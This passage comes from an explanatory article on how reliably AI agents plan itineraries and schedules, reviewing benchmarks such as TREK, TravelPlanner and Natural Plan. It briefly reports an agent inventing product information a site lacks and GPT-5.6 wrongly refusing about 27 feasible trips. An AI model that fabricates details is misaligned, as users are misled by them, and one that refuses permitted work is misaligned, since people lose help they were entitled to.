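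The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

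The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for these systems, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. The hazard per minute of human work therefore can't follow one simple curve across all lengths.

METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them, so a time horizon of a working week doesn't mean that an assistant can reliably plan a week's holiday. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

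METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Looking up the opening hours of eight sights is this kind of repetition, while fitting the sights, trains and opera into four days is closer to one long task. An assistant can get much better at long tasks and still get one of forty lookups wrong.

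### Where the first error falls

Errors also do more damage at some points in a plan than at others. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts. Every network contained a path to the answer. The agent used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by default, and they varied only how it chose its next move. It could take the move with the best immediate score, keep several high-scoring partial paths open (beam search), or simulate a few moves ahead before choosing (lookahead).

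Agents that relied on immediate scores usually left the correct path within the first few decisions and rarely returned to it. Beam search delayed the first error but didn't prevent it. Lookahead also delayed the first error, and it made recovery more common no matter when the error occurred.

The researchers then set traps, which were first moves that scored well but led to bad outcomes. All three methods performed equally well when the researchers forced the agent to make a correct first move, and all three failed when they forced it into a trap. In these tests, the first move accounted for most of the difference between the methods.

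The clash between Melk and the opera could arise in the same way. An assistant that starts with Melk might pick Saturday afternoon, the best slot for that visit alone, because the abbey has a free guided tour then. When it gets to the opera, it has to either undo the Melk visit and everything it arranged around it or leave the conflict in the plan.

Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. In their proof, the whole reward lies behind the move with the lower score, so the agent never reaches it. Beam search fails in the same way if enough other moves score higher than the good one. This worst-case result doesn't show how often real trips involve such choices. The paper also treats a language model's reasoning as a series of immediate choices, which describes current reasoning models less well because they can compare several options before committing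 to one.

Stronger models also fail more often as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, ran agents built on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The success rate fell slowly at first, then sharply. With a constant hazard, the largest losses would come at the start, so each added part seems to have carried more risk than the one before. The sharp drop came very early in website tasks and later in operating system and database tasks.

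A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. On a sample of 40 failed runs, it agreed well with a human annotator.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent keeps using an old description of a database after the columns have new names |
| Instruction | Asked for product information that the site doesn't have, the agent makes some up |
| Planning error | The agent deletes the backup before the data transfer is complete |
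| History error accumulation | A table includes deleted records by mistake, and every later analysis reuses it |
| False assumption | The agent takes certain files to be the user's without checking |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new goods, then adds a refurbished item to the cart |
| Memory limitation | Early figures drop out of the text that the model can still use |

The top four categories, which cover errors made during the work, account for 72.5% of the failures. The other three, which the paper attributes to the agent's design, account for 27.5%. History error accumulation, catastrophic forgetting and memory limitation are rare in short tasks. In a travel plan, forgetting would mean the €1,600 limit is still in the conversation but no longer affects what the assistant books for day four.

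### How errors can rise while the hazard falls

Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes as a task goes on, while Hamilton found that the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at a given point after no earlier failure, falls. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things.

A hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error at a given step in a plan that has had none so far, so errors after the first fatal one don't affect it. Self-conditioning is the tendency of a model's earlier errors to make further errors more likely. If every error is fatal, self-conditioning adds mistakes only to plans that have already failed and leaves the plan success rate unchanged. It lowers the success rate when the first error is harmless, such as a wrong price for a coffee, and makes a later critical error more likely. Sinha and colleagues measured a decline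 in accuracy, but only the part that remains with an error-free history necessarily raises the hazard rate. The largest models showed almost none of that part over 100 turns.

METR's data also don't show when an agent went wrong. Each attempt is a pass or a fail, and an agent that notices a mistake can correct it before finishing. Hamilton inferred the falling hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones, which differ in more than length.

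Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the overall hazard appear to fall. METR's results show such a mixture. Among tasks close in length to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that half of all plans are easy, with a 1% risk of a fatal error at the first step, and half are hard, with a 10% risk. Over the next 20 steps, the risk doubles in every plan, to 2% and 20%. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. By step 21, about 74% of the easy plans have survived but only 4% of the hard ones, so the average risk among the survivors is 2.9%, just over half its initial value, even though the risk in each plan has doubled.

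A falling hazard therefore doesn't show that an assistant becomes more careful towards the end of an itinerary. It does mean the friends can learn from the first claims they check. If Thursday's claims are all correct, Vienna is more likely to be a trip the assistant handles well. If one is false, they have reason to check Sunday more closely, because the trip may be hard and the assistant may have written the later days with the mistake already in the text.

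## How often complete itineraries and schedules are feasible

Researchers can measure the plan success rate directly by giving an assistant many requests and checking every plan against fixed rules. On one of the strictest tests of 2026, the best agent produced a fully feasible trip for just under half of the solvable requests. On older and narrower tests, the best systems now pass about 90% of the time. Part of the difference is due to the tests defining failure differently.

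### Micro, macro and final pass rates

Travel benchmarks usually report several scores for the same plans. The *micro pass rate* is the share of individual constraints met, counted across all plans. The *macro pass rate* is the share of plans that meet every constraint of one kind. The *final pass rate* is the share of plans that meet every constraint. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) describes this last score as the percentage of feasible plans.

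TravelPlanner, which introduced these scores, divides its 13 constraints into two kinds. Eight are "commonsense" constraints that apply to any trip, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice and using only places that exist in the benchmark's database. The other five are "hard" constraints the traveller may set on budget, cuisine, room type, house rules and means of transport.

The invented table below shows six plans, each with six commonsense and four hard constraints.

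| Plan | Commonsense met | Hard met | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| B | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 | No |
| C | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 | No |
| D | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | No |
| E | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | No |
| F | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | No |

The six plans meet 54 of 60 constraints, a micro pass rate of 90%. Three plans meet all their commonsense constraints and three meet all their hard constraints, so both macro pass rates are 50%. Only plan A meets every constraint, so the final pass rate is 17%. If all six missed constraints had been in plan F, the micro rate would still be 90%, but the final pass rate would be 83%.

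The macro rate can also be higher than the micro rate, because requests differ in how many constraints they set. If one traveller sets only a budget and the plan meets it, while another sets four conditions and the plan meets none, the two plans meet one constraint in five, but half of the plans meet all of theirs. *HiMAP-Travel* reported a result like this on TravelPlanner's test set, where its plans met 50% of the hard constraints, but 66% of the plans met all of theirs.

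### TravelPlanner scores since 2024

In 2024 an agent built on GPT-4-Turbo had a final pass rate of 0.6% on TravelPlanner, as quoted in *TREK*, a newer benchmark by Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Scores have since risen substantially, but they depend heavily on the system built around the model.

*Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares several agent designs on the same model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. One is a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. Another, AFlow, first searches for a good sequence of steps. The paper's own design, OaK, builds a structured map of the task and a set of ready-made search functions before planning. The table also includes HiMAP-Travel, which plans the days of a trip in parallel and uses Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The third column applies the product rule by raising the micro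 rate in the second column to the eighth power.

| System | Commonsense constraints met | All eight met, by the product rule | All eight met, as measured | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 81.6% | 20% | 19.1% | 15.3% |
| AFlow | 79.3% | 16% | 31.7% | 29.1% |
| OaK | 86.1% | 30% | 58.6% | 55.9% |
| HiMAP-Travel | 94.6% | 64% | 67.0% | 52.7% |

The plain agent had slightly higher micro rates (the share of individual constraints met) than AFlow on both commonsense and hard constraints. But AFlow produced almost twice as many plans that met every constraint, so it is the better choice for someone who needs complete plans.

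The product rule accurately predicts how often plans meet every constraint for the plain agent and HiMAP-Travel, but it greatly underestimates this rate for AFlow and OaK, whose missed constraints must be concentrated in fewer plans. One likely reason is that some runs end without a usable plan, which would miss all eight constraints at once. HiMAP-Travel returned a plan for every request, so this couldn't affect its score.

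In March 2026, *HiMAP-Travel* described its score of 52.65% as the state of the art, but *TriFlow* (2025) had already reported higher scores on the benchmark's smaller validation set. TriFlow uses GPT-4o, an older model, and revises each draft up to eight times. It passed 96.7% of easy requests, 95.0% of medium ones and 80.0% of hard ones, or about 91% overall if the three groups are equal in size. The earlier GPT-4-Turbo agent had failed almost every time, so most of this gain probably comes from the checking and revision rather than a better model. TravelPlanner's 13 constraints are also public and never change, so developers can build systems around them.

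Pass rates fall as requests get harder in every system with reported results by difficulty. HiMAP-Travel's plans passed for 72.4% of the easy requests in the test set, 56.3% of the medium ones and 29.3% of the hard ones. An average across all requests therefore overstates the chance that a plan for a hard trip, such as the Vienna one, will pass.

### Trips, meetings and calendars in Natural Plan

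In Natural Plan, another benchmark from 2024, the request contains all the facts the model needs, so the model only has to fit them together, not search for them. The three kinds of task are planning a trip to several cities using direct flights, meeting friends around a city when they are free, and finding a time that fits several people's calendars. When the benchmark was released, every model tested solved fewer than 5% of the ten-city trips.

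*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) includes a typical trip task. The traveller has 18 days for six cities and wants to spend four days in Tallinn, two in Prague, two in Budapest and five each in Bucharest, Dublin and Split. These stays add up to 23 days, but they fit into 18 because each of the five flight days counts towards both the departure city and the arrival city. The traveller must be in Tallinn on days 1 to 4 for a workshop, in Bucharest on days 6 to 10 for a show, and in Dublin on days 10 to 14 for a conference.

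The only order that works is Tallinn, Prague, Budapest, Bucharest, Dublin, Split. If a model swapped Prague and Budapest, at least 15 of the 18 days would still be right, but the traveller would be stuck in Tallinn, which has no direct flight to Budapest. The choice of score therefore matters here too. *Roles with Rails* (2026) describes a lenient score for trips, the share of days spent in the right city, and an exact one, which requires the right sequence of cities and lengths of stay. For meetings, the strict scorer stops at the first error, so if the plan has a late arrival at the first meeting, the model gets no credit for that meeting or any after it.

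Recent models have nearly solved much of Natural Plan. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 problems of each kind in three separate runs, without planning software. Gemini-3-flash solved 93.0% of the calendar problems, 84.4% of the meeting problems and 98.4% of the trip problems. The researchers consider the benchmark saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models.

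One of their results doesn't fit that description. GPT-5.4 solved 82.9% of the calendar tasks and 85.3% of the meetings, but only 5.3% of the trips. It did no better on trips when it passed them to a planning program, which should have made the scheduling easy. Misreading the task in the same way both times, for example by misunderstanding the rule for flight days, would explain both trip scores better than an inability to plan. Grading errors are another possible cause, because a language model compared each plan with the reference answer, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that such graders are unreliable.

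These scores show that current models can often solve a short scheduling puzzle when given all the facts. They are weak evidence of how well models plan trips when they also have to find the facts.

### TREK's 800 requests

TREK tests both. Its database contains about 212,500 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. The cities are real, but the rest is invented so that prices, times and distances are consistent. An agent can make up to 15 searches for each request, and using a tool that calculates travel times doesn't count toward that limit.

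Of the 800 requests, 533 are solvable and 267 are impossible. Each solvable request comes with a reference plan that gets a perfect score, so an agent's failure on one of these can't be due to the request being impossible. Ten researchers with PhDs and five people from the travel industry rated the reference plans for realism and for whether a traveller could follow them, and gave them 4.25 out of 5 on average.

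The scorer is a program that applies fixed rules without a language model. It checks nine dimensions, and a plan counts as fully feasible only if it scores perfectly on every one that applies. The table shows how often three of the 15 agents failed each dimension.

| Dimension | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes everything the traveller explicitly asked for | 12.8% | 19.3% | 15.0% |
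| Contains no invented items | 5.1% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| Meets unstated needs | 53.7% | 73.1% | 77.3% |
| Covers the destination (one-city trips) | 0.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Covers all destinations (longer trips) | 9.6% | 9.9% | 6.7% |
| Stays within budget | 5.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Tells solvable from impossible requests | 4.4% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Fits opening hours | 5.4% | 16.9% | 10.1% |
| Leaves enough travel time within each day | 13.3% | 50.7% | 85.4% |

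GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.9% to 50.4%. Kimi-K2.5 came second with 17.1%. The median across the 15 agents was 6.6%, and Amazon's Nova-Pro produced no fully feasible plans.

The median is a poor guide to the best assistants, because GPT-5.6 was the only leading closed model tested. Qi and colleagues could not run Anthropic's Claude models from their location, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon came out later. All 15 agents also used the same simple set-up, while some of the TravelPlanner systems described above revise their drafts. The 46.2% therefore measures one strong model from mid-2026 with basic tools, and newer models would probably do better.

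Using more tokens per request didn't compensate for a weaker model. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per request, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used 270,000 and produced a fully feasible plan 4.9% of the time.

### Travel times and unstated needs

Factual accuracy alone does not make a plan feasible. DeepSeek-V3.2 avoided invented items almost as reliably as GPT-5.6, but in 85% of its tasks it left too little time to travel between two events on the same day. Across all 15 agents, the failure rate for travel time ranged from 13.3% to 93.8%, the widest spread of any dimension. Qi and colleagues say this dimension separates agents that can plan from those that can't.

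The agents failed even though they had the information they needed. The free tool gives exactly the minimum time that the scorer requires, and the instructions tell the agent to respect it. Qwen3-Next used the tool in 95.6% of its tasks but still failed on travel time in 93.8%. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests trip planning for several people, found that missing transport within a city was about ten times as common as any other error that made plans invalid.

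The travel-time rule is stricter than real travel requires. The scorer calculates travel time at 60 kilometres an hour plus 15 minutes, or by flight if that is faster, with a minimum of 45 minutes. A plan that leaves half an hour to walk between neighbouring museums fails, although a tourist could easily follow it. So some plans fail this rule because the agent ignored an instruction, not because the schedule is impossible.

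Unstated needs caused most of GPT-5.6's failures. Most requests include a description of the travellers, such as "with pets", "elderly travelers" or "photography". The instructions include a warning that each description implies needs the bookings must meet, but the agent has to work out what those needs are. The scorer checks the bookings against a fixed list. For a traveller with pets, the hotel must offer something like pet-friendly rooms or pet beds, and a rental car must have pet seat belts or a similar feature. GPT-5.6 missed at least one such need in 53.7% of the requests that included a description, four times its next-highest failure rate.

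TREK's test for invented items can also fail a plan for including a real place. Nova-Pro scheduled a visit to the Hagia Sophia in Istanbul and failed because the building isn't in TREK's database. A travel agent would not call that an invention, although an AI agent that ignores its search results can make worse mistakes. The test can also miss an invented hotel price, because it checks the hotel's name and city but not the price stated in the plan.

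### Whether failures fall in the same plans

TREK groups its dimensions into categories, three of which apply to solvable requests. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 satisfied the traveller's stated and unstated needs in 50.7%, named only real items in 94.9%, and produced a schedule a traveller could carry out in 86.3%. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 533 (270, 506 and 460), so they appear to share a denominator and can be multiplied.

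If failures in the three categories were independent, the share of fully feasible plans would be 0.507 × 0.949 × 0.863, or 41.5%. The measured share is 46.2%, which is 246 plans instead of 221. The failures therefore occur in the same plans slightly more often than they would by chance. If they had overlapped as much as possible, 50.7% of the plans would have been feasible.

Most of this overlap probably comes from solvable requests that the agent wrongly turned down. GPT-5.6 misjudged whether a trip was possible in 4.4% of the 800 requests, or about 35. Only eight of those requests were impossible, which leaves about 27 solvable ones for which it produced no acceptable plan. The same number of tasks failed the test for invented items. A missing plan fails every category, so these are probably the same 27 tasks, which would mean that the plans GPT-5.6 did submit contained almost no invented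 items.

Excluding those 27 tasks leaves 506. GPT-5.6 met the traveller's needs in 53.4% of them and produced a workable schedule in 90.9%, so the product rule predicts that 48.5% would be fully feasible. The measured figure is 48.6%, so among submitted plans, meeting the traveller's needs and getting the timing right were almost exactly independent. The percentages are rounded, and the calculation covers only two broad categories, so it doesn't show whether errors cluster within a category. Like the results from Humanity's First Exam, it supports the product rule as a first estimate.

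### Refusing impossible trips

An assistant that always returns an itinerary will sometimes return one for an impossible trip. TREK's 267 impossible requests fall into three equal groups: the traveller insists on a hotel, attraction or type of car that isn't there, a required direct flight doesn't exist, or the budget is below the cheapest possible cost. One request, for example, is for a direct round trip between Addis Ababa and Fort-de-France in Martinique. The agent gets credit only if it refuses and gives the right reason.

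GPT-5.6 did this for 97.0% of the impossible requests, Kimi-K2.5 for 93.6% and Qwen3-Next for 23.2%. The best agents are therefore much better at recognising an impossible trip than at planning a possible one. This is partly because one missing flight is enough to make a trip impossible, while a plan needs every part to be right. The instructions also list the three possible reasons a request can be impossible, which a real traveller would not do.

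A combined score for solvable and impossible requests would overstate the agent's planning ability. GPT-5.6 responded correctly to about 63% of all 800 requests, but it produced a fully feasible plan for fewer than half of the solvable ones. It was also too cautious in some cases, wrongly rejecting roughly 27 trips. A score that counts only correct refusals would miss these errors, and an agent that refused every request could score well on it without producing any plans.

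### Budgets in TravelEval

Models without tools often go over budget. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on trips in ten Chinese cities, using 1,150 requests and a simulation that includes traffic and queues. Every model stayed within budget in fewer than 40% of its plans with each of four prompt styles. GPT-4o reached 38.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, reached 31.1%. A conventional program that the researchers wrote to follow the budget strictly reached 92.2%.

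The tested models also included GPT-5-chat, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which now have stronger successors. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the lack of tools, since a model can't add up prices it doesn't have. They also tried an agent, Claude Code, with a slightly newer Claude model. It met the budget in 57% of plans overall but in only 28% of the hard ones, which include more preferences and sometimes a deliberately tight budget. They consider this result preliminary because the model versions differed and they haven't yet run the agent on the full dataset.

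GPT-5.6 did much better on TREK, failing the budget test in 5.3% of tasks. Missing plans can explain nearly all of these failures. About half of the solvable requests in TREK set a budget only 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan. The two benchmarks use different prices and rules, but they suggest that a strong model given exact prices can usually keep to a budget, and that an older model estimating prices from memory usually fails to.

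### Whether unmet preferences should count as failures

A critic could object that these tests fail trips that are possible but disappointing. Under TREK's rules, a photographer's hotel must offer scenic rooms, sunrise calls or photography packages, and a trip whose hotel offers none of these fails just as one with an impossible flight does. Qi and colleagues admit that no survey supports the exact lists of requirements. They chose requirements that a program could check and invite others to revise them.

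The objection applies strongly to GPT-5.6, the best agent in the test. If the roughly 27 tasks without an acceptable plan account for the overlap described above, then outside those tasks the agent left out an explicit request in about 41 and broke a timing rule in about 46, with one failure each on budget and destinations. With unstated needs excluded from scoring, its success rate would rise from 46.2% to between 78% and 86%, depending on how many of these failures occurred in the same plans.

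*Trip+* (2026) scores feasibility and preferences separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's valid plans scored 0.88 out of 1 for feasibility and 0.90 for hard constraints, but only 0.64 for softer preferences. Readers can use the separate scores to decide which shortfalls matter, but can't tell from them how many plans were good in every respect.

Some unstated needs are critical, however. A traveller who uses a wheelchair can't stay in a hotel with steps at the entrance, even if the request never mentions steps. TREK's rule is too lenient here, because a hotel needs only one feature from the list for disabled travellers, so one with Braille signs and no ramp would pass. Removing the whole dimension would mean accepting some plans that the traveller couldn't use, so neither version of the score gives the true rate of unusable plans.

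Dropping TravelPlanner's ban on repeated restaurants, which seems open to the same objection, would change little for the better systems. HiMAP-Travel met the rules against repeated restaurants and attractions in all its test plans, but nearly half of those plans failed for other reasons.

The weaker agents in TREK would still fail most of the solvable tasks if the scorer ignored unstated needs. Kimi-K2.5 produced a workable schedule in 44.8% of these tasks, the highest share after GPT-5.6, so none of the other 14 agents could have passed more than 45% even if the scorer had ignored every preference. A more realistic minimum travel time would help them more, because short walks would no longer count as impossible journeys.

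## Whether models can satisfy constraints that span the whole plan

Many of the failed plans in TREK listed real places, with visits during opening hours, but left too little time to travel between them. Checking one item at a time can't find this kind of fault, and checking every pair isn't always enough either.

Suppose a traveller wants to see four museums in one day. All four are open from 10:00 to 14:00, each visit takes 90 minutes, and travel between any two takes 20. Any two visits fit, because they need 90 + 20 + 90 = 200 of the 240 minutes, but three need 310. A checker could therefore approve every museum and all six pairs even though the traveller can see only two of the four.

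If an itinerary just lists three museums under "Thursday morning", no single line is wrong, even though the three visits together don't fit in the morning. Exact times would make the problem visible in one line, because the third visit would run from 13:40 to 15:10.

The number of possible conflicts can grow faster than the number of claims. Twelve bookings form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and 24 bookings form 276. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of conflicting, a plan with 12 bookings would be free of conflicts 52% of the time, and one with 24 bookings only 6% of the time. Real plans do better because most pairs can't conflict. For example, a museum visit on Thursday and a flight on Sunday affect each other only through the budget.

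The 66 pairs of bookings matter more for writing a plan than for checking one. If the plan has exact times, a checker can sort the bookings by start time, check the 11 gaps between them and add up the prices once. But an assistant that moves one booking may create a conflict with any of the other 11, and 12 bookings can go in about 479 million orders.

*PlanningBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks for testing and training models, attributes many failures to parts of a plan that don't fit together rather than to a misunderstanding of the task. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang and colleagues found that agents met most individual requirements, but only 35.0% of the best agent's travel plans were fully correct.

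### The dispute over whether language models can plan

Researchers often test planning with puzzles written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL task gives a starting situation, a goal, and a set of actions, each with preconditions that must be true before it and effects that describe what it changes. For example, a truck can drive from Paris to London only if it is in Paris, and afterwards it is in London. Each step therefore depends on the steps before it, as in an itinerary, and a program can check the whole plan without any judgement.

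The early results were poor. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published a critical study of models' planning abilities and PlanBench, a benchmark made of such puzzles. The models' plans often looked plausible but failed the check, especially when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help with planning if a separate, reliable program checks the result. The puzzles were small. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks, which involve restacking blocks, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

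Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, argue that this conclusion no longer holds for newer models. For the 2026 version of the paper, they generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of puzzle, to reduce the risk that models had seen the tasks in training. Some Blocksworld tasks had as many as 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. Every answer was checked by a validator, a program that applies fixed rules to decide whether a plan is valid. For comparison, they also ran classical planners, which search systematically through possible sequences of actions, for up to 30 minutes per task.

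| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (older classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the scrambled version, random strings replaced all the names, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Every model that had solved any tasks did worse, so the meaning of the words had been helping them somewhat. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the original puzzle in its written reasoning anyway, but only for four of the eight kinds of puzzle. On the other four, its score fell only from 141 tasks to 134, so familiarity with well-known puzzles can't explain most of its success.

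Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners depends on the mix of tasks. It solved 44 of the 45 tasks about serving sandwiches to children with allergies, while the best planner solved 31. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, it solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Running all three of the study's classical planners and keeping any valid plan would have solved at least 253 tasks.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a much wider gap. GPT-5.2 solved all 96 tasks in two kinds of puzzle, while the better of two classical planners solved 53. But the researchers chose tasks to strain classical planners, and they stopped each run after five minutes.

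These results show that a language model can produce long valid plans without help, but not that it can plan a trip. The tasks contain no clock times or prices, and Corrêa and colleagues describe planning with time and numbers as an open challenge. The models also received every relevant fact, and any valid plan counted as a success.

### What a 1,729-step plan implies about errors per step

Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Since a single inapplicable action makes a plan invalid, plans this long suggest a very low error rate per step. If errors were independent and occurred in 1% of steps, a model would complete 1,729 steps correctly about once in 35 million attempts. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would succeed 18% of the time. To have an even chance, it would need to make about one error per 2,500 steps.

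The error rate for that task therefore can't have been 1%, but the plan doesn't show that it was as low as one in 2,500. The plan lengths that Corrêa and colleagues give are for plans that passed. Suppose a model makes a fatal error in 0.3% of steps and attempts 20 tasks of 1,000 steps each. It will solve about one of them, and anyone who looked only at that plan would see 1,000 correct steps and conclude that the model hardly ever makes mistakes. A fair estimate would also need the position of the first error in each failed plan. GPT-5 failed ten of the 45 tasks of the kind that produced its longest plan.

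GPT-5's 1,729-step plan was also repetitive. In the puzzle, an elevator takes up to 470 passengers to their floors. Serving passengers one at a time takes up to four actions each: go to the passenger's floor, let the passenger in, go to the destination and let the passenger out. GPT-5 probably did something close to this, since its plan was longer than any that the classical planner LAMA found for these tasks. If so, most of the steps followed a simple routine. An itinerary with 40 critical claims has fewer steps, but each claim depends on a separate fact, so getting one museum's hours right doesn't help with the next museum's.

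### Planning in advance and acting step by step

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues reported a much less favourable result in October 2026, in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, each with a hidden PDDL version for checking the answers. Forty tasks were solvable, with shortest solutions of 2 to 63 steps, and ten were impossible. Besides standard puzzles, the tasks included assigning hospital beds and distributing traffic among computer servers.

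The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in two settings. In one, the model wrote the complete plan in advance. In the other, it acted as an agent, taking one action at a time, and could request the current state of the world at any point. An action whose preconditions weren't met ended the attempt.

GPT-4o had the best result in both conditions, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it planned in advance with an instruction to reason first, and 40.0% when it acted. With only 40 solvable tasks, both figures are imprecise, but their 95% confidence intervals (65% to 90% and 25% to 55%) don't overlap.

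Acting should have been at least as easy as planning in advance, because an agent can write the same full plan first and then carry it out one step at a time. The researchers prove that an agent that does this would do no worse than the same model planning in advance, as long as it has enough moves, and their limit allowed enough.

The agents requested the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. In 58% of the attempts that included any action, they never requested it. About two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action that wasn't possible at that point.

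Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents more likely failed because they committed to single actions before they had a complete plan than because they checked the state too rarely. A travel assistant could fail in the same way by booking a non-refundable hotel before working out which days the trip will cover. Too few state checks can't be the whole explanation, because a model that plans in advance doesn't check the state at all.

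The rule that one impossible action ends the attempt also lowered the agents' scores. A real booking site would usually reject an impossible request and let the agent try again. The rule is appropriate for actions that can't be undone, such as a non-refundable payment.

### How much the models' age and size explain

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for such models. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, which is newer than all four but also lacks built-in reasoning, solved 20 of 360 tasks, while GPT-5 solved 205.

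*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning more directly by comparing one model's results with and without it. The paper tested models without tools on 1,000 planning problems written in Bangla, including journeys, work rosters and clinic appointments. The open model Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct plan for 19.5% of the solvable problems when it had to answer immediately and 76.9% when it could reason first. The newest model in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol, was correct on 98.4%, even at a low reasoning setting.

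Model size matters too, although OpenAI and Google don't disclose it for the four older models. When given a simple request for a plan, GPT-4o solved 57.5% of the tasks and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini solved 12.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 45.0% and Flash-Lite solved 25.0%.

Reasoning and newer training therefore probably explain most of the difference between the two sides of the dispute on planning in advance. Easier tasks can't explain the newer models' success, because Corrêa and colleagues' tasks were often much longer.

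The age of the four models doesn't explain why they did worse when they acted than when they planned. The study can't show whether current models have the same weakness. Newer agents, such as those in *DeepPlanning*, seem to look things up more often, but agents in TREK broke the travel-time rule despite frequent lookups.

### What happens as constraints are added

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints to ordinary planning puzzles while keeping each puzzle solvable. In one example, an agent has to reach a red ball in a building with four rooms, which takes four actions without constraints. The added constraints require the green door to stay locked, the agent to visit room 1 at some point, and a purple box to be in room 3 at that time or later. The shortest solution then takes 14 actions, because the agent has to carry the box the long way round.

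None of these constraints is difficult on its own, but each restricts how the agent can satisfy the others. DeepSeek-R1 found a route to the ball but did not leave the box in the right room. OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up the box without first turning to face it.

The table shows how often o3 found the shortest valid plan in Blocksworld, with 30 problems for each number of constraints. The last column shows what the rate would be if each constraint multiplied the chance of success by 0.76, the result for one constraint.

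| Constraints | Shortest plan found | Predicted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 30% | 44% |
| 5 | 26% | 25% |
| 7 | 10% | 15% |
| 10 | 0% | 6% |

Each row has so few problems that chance could explain the differences between the two columns. Multiplication therefore describes this decline reasonably well, even though the constraints interact. The added constraints also made the shortest plans longer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more constraints from that of more steps.

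Travellers seldom need the shortest possible plan, so these scores are stricter than a trip requires. Mantenoglou and colleagues also counted valid plans that were longer than necessary. Even so, most models didn't produce a valid plan of any length on most problems with ten constraints. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The decline was steeper in *WorldTravel* (2026), a travel benchmark with closely linked constraints. The average share of feasible plans fell from 36.3% for trips with six or seven hard constraints to 18.3% with eight or nine and 3.4% with ten or eleven. If every constraint had the same independent chance of being met, the share would have fallen only to about 19% with ten or eleven. The steeper drop is what one would expect if each new constraint could conflict with several earlier ones, though trips with more constraints may also be harder in other ways. The hardest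 constraints for every model were timed-entry slots, which fix a visit to a particular time so that everything else that day has to fit around it.

### Conflicts between two items and conflicts among several

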